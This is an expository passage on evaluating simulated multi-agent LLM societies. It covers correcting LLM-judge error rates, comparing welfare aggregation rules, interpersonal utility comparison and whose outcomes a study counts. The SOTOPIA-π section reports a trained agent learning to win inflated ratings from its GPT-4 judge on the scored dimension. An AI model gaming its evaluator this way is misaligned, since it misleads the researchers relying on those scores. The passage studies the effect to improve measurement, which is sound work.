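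Something similar may have affected one of Kamoi and colleagues' comparisons. In their main experiment, o4-mini flagged an average of 2.6 cases of evasion or unclear intent in each conversation between people, and none in the conversations that GPT-4.1 generated one turn at a time with an ordinary prompt. But o4-mini over-detected these two behaviours more than any others in the validation sample, flagging 80 turns against about 27 for the average annotator. Since it flagged none in GPT-4.1's conversations, the false alarms in this comparison must all be in the human conversations. If only a third of the flags there were correct, the real difference would be about 0.9 cases per conversation instead of 2.6.

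That estimate is rough because the validation results do not separate human conversations from simulated ones. o4-mini also missed most interruptions, which probably makes the human conversations look more collaborative than they were. GPT-4.1 is probably still smoother than people, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the judge. Terse speech may look evasive in a transcript, in which case the judge is scoring people lower for how they talk.

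### Correcting the reported rate

If we know the judge's sensitivity and specificity, we can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

$$p = \frac{q + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Epidemiologists apply the same correction when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. It works only if the denominator is above zero, which means the judge must do better than guessing.

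To find the two error rates, people label a random sample of acts without seeing the judge's answers. Suppose they label 200 acts by polite agents and find 100 cooperative and 100 uncooperative. The judge labelled 90 of the first hundred as cooperative and 70 of the second as uncooperative, so its sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity is 0.7. A similar sample of blunt agents gives 0.9 for both. The corrected rates are then

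$$p_{\text{blunt}} = \frac{0.50 + 0.9 - 1}{0.9 + 0.9 - 1} = \frac{0.40}{0.80} = 0.50$$

$$p_{\text{polite}} = \frac{0.60 + 0.7 - 1}{0.9 + 0.7 - 1} = \frac{0.30}{0.60} = 0.50$$

The false difference disappears only because the researcher estimated the errors separately for each group. Pooling the two samples would give a specificity of 0.8 for both groups. The corrected rates would be 0.43 for blunt agents and 0.57 for polite ones, and the false difference would grow from 10 points to 14. A validation sample drawn from only one model or one prompt could cause the same kind of error.

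The correction also makes the estimate less precise, because the error rates come from a limited number of human labels. With 1,000 judge labels and 200 human labels in each group, the standard error of the corrected difference is about 6.2 points. The researcher can no longer claim that politeness raises cooperation, but also cannot rule out a real effect of 10 points. The 400 human labels alone would give a standard error of 5 points. The corrected estimate is less precise because the formula does not use those labels to estimate the rate of cooperation directly.

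A simpler correction uses that information. It takes the judge's rate for the large set of acts and adds the average difference between the human and judge labels in the small set:

$$\hat p = \bar J + (\bar H_s - \bar J_s)$$

Here $\bar J$ is the judge's rate for the 1,000 acts, and $\bar H_s$ and $\bar J_s$ are the human and judge rates for the 200 acts that people labelled. For the polite agents this gives 0.60 + (0.50 − 0.60) = 0.50, as before, and the standard error of the difference between the groups falls to about 4.4 points. Labelling another 58 acts by hand in each group would have given the same precision, so the 1,000 judge labels are useful, but far less so than 1,000 human labels would be.

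The first formula is still useful when the labelled acts come from runs with a different share of defections. A researcher studying rare betrayals might write extra scenarios in which agents betray one another often, to get enough examples to label. The betrayal rate in those scenarios can't be used to estimate the rate in the main study, but the judge's error rates may still apply there if the betrayals in both sets read similarly.

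A judge also has to be much more accurate when the behaviour is rare. The average annotator found unclear intent in 9.8 of the 1,080 turns that Kamoi and colleagues used, and o4-mini flagged 42. Even if those 42 included every turn that the annotator found, the other 32 would be false alarms out of about 1,070 turns. o4-mini would then have a specificity of 97%, yet its count is still about four times the annotator's.

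All of these standard errors assume that acts are independent, but acts in the same run usually resemble one another because one broken promise tends to lead to others. It is better to sample whole runs for human labelling and estimate the standard errors from the variation between runs, which will usually make them larger.

### When agents train on the judge's scores

Error rates from one set of agents may not hold for the next, and training is an obvious reason they would change. *SOTOPIA-π*, a 2024 follow-up to SOTOPIA, is an early example. The researchers wanted to make a small language model, Mistral-7B, better at achieving its characters' private goals. They had agents hold conversations, used GPT-4 to score goal completion, and trained the model on the high-scoring conversations. Some of these were between copies of GPT-4 and others between copies of Mistral-7B.

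They then tested each version against a GPT-3.5 partner in 14 difficult scenarios, and both GPT-4 and people rated goal completion from 0 to 10:

| Agent | GPT-4's rating | Human rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B before training | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| Trained on its own best conversations | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 |
| Trained on GPT-4's best conversations | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 |
| Trained on GPT-4's, then its own | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |
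| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |

The fully trained model had almost caught up with GPT-4 in GPT-4's ratings but was still nearly a point behind in human ratings. Training did help, since the human ratings also rose, but they rose by only 1.40 points, compared with 2.46 for GPT-4's ratings.

These figures come from only 28 conversations per agent. On the human ratings, the p-value is 0.059 for the improvement over the untrained model and 0.213 for the remaining difference from GPT-4. The growth of the gap is still a warning, but its size is uncertain.

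GPT-4's ratings exceeded human ratings by an average of 0.84 across SOTOPIA's seven dimensions before training and 0.85 after. The gap grew on goal completion, which the researchers had used to select the training data, and on how much the characters learned, but it shrank on believability. This fits the idea that the model learned to get high ratings from GPT-4 on the dimension used to select its training data.

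Imitation may also explain the increase in the gap. Most of the increase appeared when the model trained on GPT-4's conversations, so it may have picked up a style that GPT-4 rates highly. Training only on its own conversations increased the gap much less. But GPT-4's rating of itself exceeded the human rating by only 0.64, so GPT-4's bias toward its own style probably doesn't fully explain the increase.

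The judge in this experiment was a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, so we cannot tell from these results how large the gap would be with a current judge. The lengthening replies in the 2025 training on social encounters showed that the problem persists. If training taught agents to apologise warmly after every broken promise, the judge's specificity would fall for the trained agents alone. If it fell from 0.9 to 0.7, a model that cooperated half the time before and after training would appear to cooperate 10 percentage points more often after it.

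A team that trains on a judge's scores needs fresh human labels for the trained agents. Using a different judge for the final evaluation helps if the two judges make different mistakes. YS and colleagues rescored 360 transcripts with Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that its scores had a rank correlation of 0.92 with GPT-5.2's across combinations of model and prompting method. This agreement is evidence that neither judge favors agents from its own model family, but both could still overrate the same kind of language.

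### When people disagree

A sceptic can object that all of this treats human labels as the truth. In the validation by Kamoi and colleagues, which used five doctoral students as annotators, the average correlation between one annotator and the rest was 0.44 for overall collaborativeness, 0.21 for unclear intent and practically zero for misunderstanding. If people cannot agree on which turns are unclear, it is hard to say that o4-mini found too many, or that adjusting its count to match the annotators' labels would make it more accurate.

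o4-mini even had a higher correlation with the human ratings of overall collaborativeness than the annotators had with one another. One could take this to mean that it judges better than a typical person. It does suggest that o4-mini predicts the average rating at least as well as one annotator does, but the average reader may be wrong too. Suppose people recognise every cooperative act but mistake a fifth of the polite agents' defections for cooperation. They would put the polite agents' rate at 0.60, and so would any correction based on their labels. The false difference would survive with human approval.

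The objection is strongest when annotators disagree about values. Bob may think that an apology makes up for three extra lobsters, while Carol does not, and neither has made an error, so there is no single true rate to recover. A researcher can still score each act by the share of annotators who call it cooperative, so an act with three votes out of five scores 0.6. The simpler correction works with these scores, whereas sensitivity and specificity require a yes or no for every act. Reporting the result for each annotator separately would also show whether the conclusion depends on whose view the study adopts.

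Disagreements about facts need a different remedy, because the researcher can often set up the simulation to record the answer. If the program records that Alice landed 15 lobsters after agreeing to a limit of 10, annotators don't need to vote on whether she exceeded it. The researcher can ask the judge that question about many episodes and compare its answers with the log. The judge's transcript must contain the relevant facts, or the test will penalise the judge for not knowing what it was never shown.

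To test for the influence of manners, the researcher can write the episodes in sets of four:

| | Polite wording | Blunt wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps the limit** | Alice thanks everyone and lands 10 | Alice grumbles and lands 10 |
| **Breaks the limit** | Alice thanks everyone and lands 15 | Alice grumbles and lands 15 |

A judge that labels conduct should give the same label to polite and blunt versions of the same conduct. If it labels 30% of the polite breaches cooperative but only 10% of the blunt ones, its specificity depends on tone. With 100 breaches in each style, that difference would be more than 3.5 standard errors from zero. Having people label the same episodes would show whether they share the bias.

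Invented episodes are usually tidier than real transcripts, so the error rates may not transfer exactly. A researcher can therefore also rewrite the dialogue in real transcripts in a neutral tone and score them again. The rewriting must preserve every promise, threat and number, and someone other than the judge should check that it does.

Both tests should allow for the fact that speech can itself be cooperative or coercive. Alice cooperates when she warns Bob that the stock is falling, just as Bob coerced her when he threatened to sink her boat. SOTOPIA-TOM scores this kind of speech by what it conveys, to whom and when. For the fishery, a judge could record separately whether Alice made a promise, whether she kept it, whether she told the others something they needed to know, and how friendly she sounded. The researcher can then decide which of these count as cooperation, and a reader who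 disagrees can, for example, leave friendliness out.

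## Whose welfare is counted and how it is added up

Suppose a researcher knows exactly how many lobsters each of three fishers would land in a season under two plans. If all three keep to a limit, they land 10 each. If Alice takes over the best grounds with a bigger boat, she lands 28, and Bob and Carol land 4 each. To say which plan is better for the village, the researcher still needs a rule for combining the three catches into one number.

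Four rules are common. The sum adds up everyone's outcomes, and the minimum looks only at the worst-off person. Nash welfare, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the outcomes together. Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality:

$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |u_i - u_j|}{2N\sum_{i} u_i}$$

Here $u_i$ is the outcome for person $i$ and $N$ is the number of people. Under the second plan, Alice has 24 more lobsters than Bob and 24 more than Carol. The double sum counts each gap twice, so it equals 96, and dividing by 2 × 3 × 36 gives a Gini coefficient of 0.44.

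| Rule | 10, 10, 10 | 28, 4, 4 | Preferred plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 30 | 36 | Second |
| Minimum | 10 | 4 | First |
| Product (Nash welfare) | 1,000 | 448 | First |
| Equality | 1 | 0.56 | First |

One fact supports using the sum here: if Alice gave Bob and Carol eight lobsters each, all three would have 12, which is better for everybody than the first plan. But the sum is 36 whether or not she shares, so it measures what the village could share out rather than what Bob and Carol actually have.

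The rules also differ in how much inequality they allow. If Bob and Carol stay at 4, the unequal plan has the higher sum once Alice lands 23 lobsters and the higher product once she lands 63. It never has the higher minimum, and by that rule even 5 lobsters each is better than 100 for Alice, 100 for Bob and 4 for Carol. Equality doesn't depend on the total catch, so one lobster each scores a perfect 1. For three people, the lowest possible equality score is a third, when one person has everything, so 0.56 is in the lower half of the range.

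The average and the sum rank outcomes in the same order as long as the group's membership doesn't change. In Rehm's fishery, however, groups could vote members out. Suppose five fishers get 6 units each, then expel one and get 7 each. The total falls from 30 to 28, while the average rises from 6 to 7. If the expelled fisher gets nothing and still counts, the average falls to 5.6. The researcher has to decide whether to keep counting people who have left the group.

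### Four measures for one commons

GovSim's designers reported several measures because they thought no single one was enough. Researchers studying learning agents had reached the same view earlier. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) describes a video game its researchers built, in which agents collect apples. Apples grow back faster when more uncollected apples are nearby, and a patch that the agents strip bare stays bare until the game restarts. An agent can also use a beam to remove another agent from the game for 25 steps.

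For $N$ agents and an episode of $T$ steps, they defined efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace as

$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_{i} R^i}{T}\right] \qquad E = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |R^i - R^j|}{2N\sum_{i} R^i}$$

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} t^i\right] \qquad P = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[NT - \sum_{i}\sum_{t} I(o^i_t)\right]}{T}$$

Here $R^i$ is agent $i$'s total reward, $t^i$ is the average time at which it collects a reward, and $I(o^i_t)$ is 1 if the agent is out of the game at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over episodes.

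Efficiency is the sum across players divided by the length of the episode, although the accompanying text calls it an average over players. The difference doesn't affect a ranking unless the number of players or the length changes. Peace is the average number of agents in play. If 12 agents each spend 100 of 1,000 steps knocked out, peace is 10.8.

The sustainability score depends only on when agents collect apples. Agents that collect steadily for 1,000 steps score about 500, and agents that exhaust the apples halfway through score about 250. But an agent that collects a single apple at step 990 scores 990, so the score is of little use without a measure of efficiency.

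The agents went through three phases during training. At first they wandered at random and the apples stayed plentiful. Then they became good at harvesting and destroyed the stock, until they were collecting less than half as many apples as they had at first. Finally, efficiency and sustainability recovered to slightly above their original levels, while peace steadily declined. The agents had learned to knock each other out with the beam, which left fewer of them harvesting at any time and let the apples grow back. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents learned much less sustainable behaviour.

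Someone who saw only efficiency would mistake this result for agents learning to share a commons. A lobster stock could recover in the same way if fishers kept disabling each other's boats. The result also complicates Leibo and colleagues' decision to count frequent use of a similar beam as defection, because the total harvest in the apple game rose as agents used the beam more.

In another experiment, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of twelve agents. That agent took over a small territory, kept the others out, harvested sustainably and collected more apples than they did. The researchers also found more inequality on maps where agents could shut one another out of an area. None of the four formulas determines how much equality or peace the group should give up for a larger harvest.

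### Comparing one person's gain with another's loss

Welfare is harder to add up than lobsters or apples because it depends on how much each person benefits from them. The same ten lobsters might save Bob's house if he is in debt but make little difference to Alice.

Economists call a number that stands for how good an outcome is for someone a utility. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, first published in 1955, John Harsanyi began from the defeat of a simple idea. Critics had persuaded economists that social welfare could not be a sum of utilities that anyone can measure and compare by intuition. Abram Bergson had proposed replacing the sum with any function of economic and social variables that fits one's ethical views. Harsanyi argued that the choice was narrower. If individuals and society both rank risky prospects consistently, and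 society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then social welfare must be a weighted sum:

$$W = \sum_{i} a_i U_i$$

Setting the weights $a_i$ requires a comparison between people's utilities that cannot come from their choices. If we multiply all of Bob's utilities by ten, the new numbers describe exactly the same choices, but an unweighted sum now counts him ten times as much.

In 1970, Amartya Sen distinguished comparing levels of welfare (whether Bob is worse off than Alice) from comparing differences (whether Bob would gain more from a lobster than Alice would lose). Either comparison might be possible without the other. Ranking outcomes by minimum welfare requires comparing only levels, while ranking them by total welfare requires comparing only differences.

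The product doesn't require comparing different people's units, since multiplying Bob's scale by ten multiplies both plans' scores by ten. But it needs a zero point for each person. Suppose each fisher has savings worth 20 lobsters. If the researcher includes them, the first plan scores 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000 and the second scores 48 × 24 × 24 = 27,648, so the unequal plan now scores higher. Nash's theory of bargaining sets the zero at what each side would get without an agreement, but a narrated simulation may never show what that is.

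Binmore (2009) opens *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* by noting that even Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, saw a problem with adding up different people's happiness. Bentham conceded that one person's happiness never becomes another's, and that "you might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears". Binmore remarks that there are at least as many views on how to compare people's welfare as there are authors on the subject.

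List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, likens comparing different people's utility to translation. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that conflicting translations may fit everything a speaker says and does. List finds that conflicting comparisons of utility can likewise fit even the strongest evidence, though he thinks there are non-arbitrary ways to choose between them. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argues that we should make these comparisons because we cannot answer questions about equality and distribution without them. He draws on Francis Edgeworth's idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness, the smallest improvement a person can notice, as a possible common unit.

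Alice and Bob exist only as text, so nobody can test what they are able to notice. But a researcher can stipulate how their welfare compares, which is impossible with real people. For example, the researcher can declare that a lobster is worth twice as much to Bob as to Alice because of his debts. This is a good assumption if the study states it, and the researcher can vary it to see when the preferred plan changes.

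### What the contest avoids, and what it does not

Smith and colleagues cite Harsanyi, Sen and Binmore in the contest report and say they can "sidestep" the problem by scoring an agent on the share of the group that plays cooperative strategies.

This works when cooperation makes everybody better off. To say that all three fishers do better with 12 lobsters than with 10, we only have to compare how each fisher does in the two cases. Dawes's definition of a social dilemma has the same advantage, which is a good reason to build a contest around mutual gain.

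The problem comes back when people can cooperate in more than one way. In an invented version of the contest's pub scenario, three friends can all go to the Anchor, which is worth 10, 10 and 2 to them, or all go to the Crown, which is worth 6, 6 and 9. The share of cooperators is 100% in both cases, but the sum is higher at the Anchor (22 to 21) and the minimum is higher at the Crown (6 to 2). A measure that treats the two evenings as equal leaves welfare out, which is acceptable in a measure of cooperation as long as nobody reads it as a measure of how well the group fared.

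Smith and colleagues also say that rescaling the published scores from 0 to 1 makes them "directly comparable" across scenarios and agents. If a researcher rescales each person's outcomes before adding them, the rescaling sets the weights in Harsanyi's formula.

For example, say that Alice's boat can land between 0 and 100 lobsters in a season and Bob's between 0 and 10. They can fish by one of two schedules:

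| | Schedule A | Schedule B |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's catch | 40 | 60 |
| Bob's catch | 8 | 5 |
| Sum of catches | 48 | 65 |
| Rescaled sum, if Bob's maximum is 10 | 0.40 + 0.80 = 1.20 | 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10 |
| Rescaled sum, if Bob's maximum is 20 | 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.80 | 0.60 + 0.25 = 0.85 |

With the original boats, rescaling makes one of Bob's lobsters count as much as ten of Alice's, and schedule A wins. If Bob buys a boat that could land 20 lobsters but everyone's catch stays the same, each of his lobsters counts half as much because he could have caught more, and schedule B wins. Adding the raw catches also involves a comparison between Alice and Bob, since it assumes that a lobster is worth the same to both of them.

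The contest used one minimum and maximum per scenario, so it compares welfare between scenarios when the organisers average their scores. The gap between the worst and best possible evening at the pub then counts as much as the gap between the worst and best possible defence against raiders. For ranking entries, this is as ordinary as giving two exams equal weight. It would become a claim about welfare only if someone used the contest's average of 0.426 to measure how well the characters' lives went.

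### Safety, friendship and dignity

So far each fisher's outcome has been a single number, but people also care about things that a count of lobsters doesn't measure. One solution is to write some of these things into the program. In *Law in Silico* (2025), a simulation of a society with laws, the prompt for workers defines their welfare as a combination of higher wages, better safety investments, more reasonable hours and cash on hand. It also includes a warning that they cannot survive if they run out of money.

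This includes safety in the measure, but only as money spent on it. An employer who buys expensive equipment that nobody uses would improve the workers' recorded welfare, while one who prevents accidents by slowing the work down might not. The definition also lists the components of welfare without saying how many dollars an hour of rest is worth, which leaves that trade-off to each worker's language model. The prompt tells the workers to maximise welfare in this sense, so their pursuit of it is not evidence that the definition is good.

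A simulator from the United Nations University (UNU) can track variables such as morale and health alongside a budget. It can also have a language model reconstruct a variable's history from the log of a finished run. The two methods could produce graphs of morale that look identical, so researchers should report which one they used.

The safest course is often to keep the goods separate and calculate the exchange rate at which the verdict changes. Suppose one plan lands 36 lobsters and injures a fisher, while the other lands 30 and injures nobody. The first plan is better only if avoiding the injury is worth less than six lobsters. Most readers can judge whether it is without agreeing on exactly how many lobsters it is worth. The method helps less with dignity, because it is hard to define a unit of humiliation. Readers may learn more from a plain statement that Bob had to beg Alice for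 bait than from a score.

### Asking the characters how they fare

A researcher could also ask Bob how his life is going. Vezhnevets and colleagues list answers to questionnaires among the outcomes that a Concordia experiment can measure. A question such as "How satisfied are you with your life here, from 0 to 10?" lets each character consider debts, friendships and insults together. It is best to ask a saved copy of the character and then discard the copy, because otherwise the question enters Bob's memory and may prompt him to look for problems in his life.

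Comparing answers across reruns can show which events matter. If Bob's average answer is 7 when nobody cuts his line and 4 when Alice does, with everything else the same, then cutting the line changes what he says about his life, even though no variable records it. Vezhnevets and colleagues recommend varying the details and the way of asking to check that a result does not depend on one wording.

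The answer depends on what Bob knows. If he never finds out about Alice's extra traps, he may report an excellent season while she takes lobsters that would have been his. His report fits better with the view of some philosophers that a life goes well if it feels good to the person living it. The log of catches is closer to the view of others that a life goes well if people actually get what they want.

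When Bob says 7, the language model has produced a plausible answer for a man with his biography and memories. Vezhnevets and colleagues stress that Concordia's agents have no utility function "under the hood", so the 7 does not measure a hidden level of welfare. We can check whether it fits the story, but the simulation contains no further fact about how Bob feels that could prove it wrong. The same researchers write that agents will find meaning in whatever the surrounding culture does, but add "at least they will say so".

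The answers also don't show how real fishers would feel. The training data may contain many stories in which fishers are poor but proud, and Bob may say 7 because characters like him usually do. Vezhnevets and colleagues warn that researchers may end up studying stereotypes of people instead of their experience, especially for minority groups. To support a claim about real villages, researchers would need to compare the simulated answers with real villagers' answers to the same questions. Showing that a model predicts how fishers vote would not be enough, because a model can represent a group well on one question and badly on another.

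Questionnaires do not remove the problem of comparing people either. If Bob rates his life 7 and Carol rates hers 5, she may be worse off, or she may just give lower ratings. To adjust for this, survey researchers sometimes have everyone rate the same short description of another person's life. If Bob gives the described life a 6 and Carol gives it a 4, each has placed their own life one point above it, and the apparent gap disappears. This assumes that both see the described life the same way, and List says that evidence alone cannot establish this kind of assumption.

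### The employer in the strike

These methods all count only the people the researcher includes. The contest's strike scenario has workers, a labour organiser and a boss who has cut wages. Smith and colleagues describe the higher wages that a strike can win as "benefiting all", but they benefit all the workers at the boss's expense.

With invented numbers, say that five workers earn 10 each after the wage cut and the boss makes a profit of 40. A successful strike leaves each worker with 13, after subtracting the pay lost while striking. The table shows two possibilities for the boss, who might run a business that can absorb the cost or one that barely survives:

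| | No strike | Strike, resilient business | Strike, fragile business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each worker | 10 | 13 | 13 |
| Boss | 40 | 15 | 5 |
| Sum, workers only | 50 | 65 | 65 |
| Sum, everyone | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| Minimum, everyone | 10 | 13 | 5 |
| Product, everyone | 4.0 million | 5.6 million | 1.9 million |
| Equality, everyone | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

The strike is a success in both cases if only the workers are counted. If the boss is counted too, the strike at the resilient business is a failure by the sum but still a success by the other three rules, and the strike at the fragile business is a success only by equality. Two researchers who agree on every outcome in the log could therefore disagree about whether the strike succeeded because only one of them counted the boss.

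Smith and colleagues write that defecting typically led to lower social welfare. In this example, defecting does lower the workers' welfare. But if social welfare is the sum of everyone's welfare, a strike-breaker who causes the strike to fail raises it from 80 to 90 in the resilient business.

Someone who thinks that the boss should count for less can give the boss's profit a lower weight. In the resilient business, the workers gain 15 in total and the boss loses 25, so the strike raises the weighted total if a unit of the boss's profit counts for less than 0.6 of a unit of wages. *Interpersonal comparison in egalitarian societies* (Binmore, 2010) considers how to weigh the conflicting interests of different classes of people. It examines the theoretical difficulties of extending Binmore's earlier work from a society of two citizens to larger ones.

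Economists who study strikes in simple games also count the employer's earnings. Gose (2016), in *Data for: Strike, coordination, and dismissal in uniform wage settings*, summarises an experiment in which one employer offers wages and 12 employees choose how hard to work. When the employer had to pay everyone the same, adding strikes and coordination increased the employees' share of total earnings but did not stop some of them from shirking. Adding the risk of dismissal then raised wages, reduced shirking and increased total earnings. Because the researchers tracked total earnings as well as the employees' share, they could distinguish a larger share from a larger total, which would have been impossible with a score based only on the employees' earnings.

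Leaving the boss out is reasonable if the question is whether workers can act together. The result should then be described as a measure of acting together, since collusion requires that too. The lobster agreement also affects people outside the simulation. When Alice, Bob and Carol limit their catch, the people who buy their lobsters may pay more, and to them the agreement resembles a cartel. People who fish there in twenty years would benefit from it.

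In a narrated simulation, the narrator can introduce new people in the middle of a run, which complicates adding up welfare. If an event statement mentions forty hungry families in the next village, a judge who counts everyone will reach a different total from one who counts only the three fishers, and another narrator might never have mentioned the families. Before the run, the researcher can list whose outcomes will count and state a rule for newcomers, such as reporting effects on them separately from the main score.
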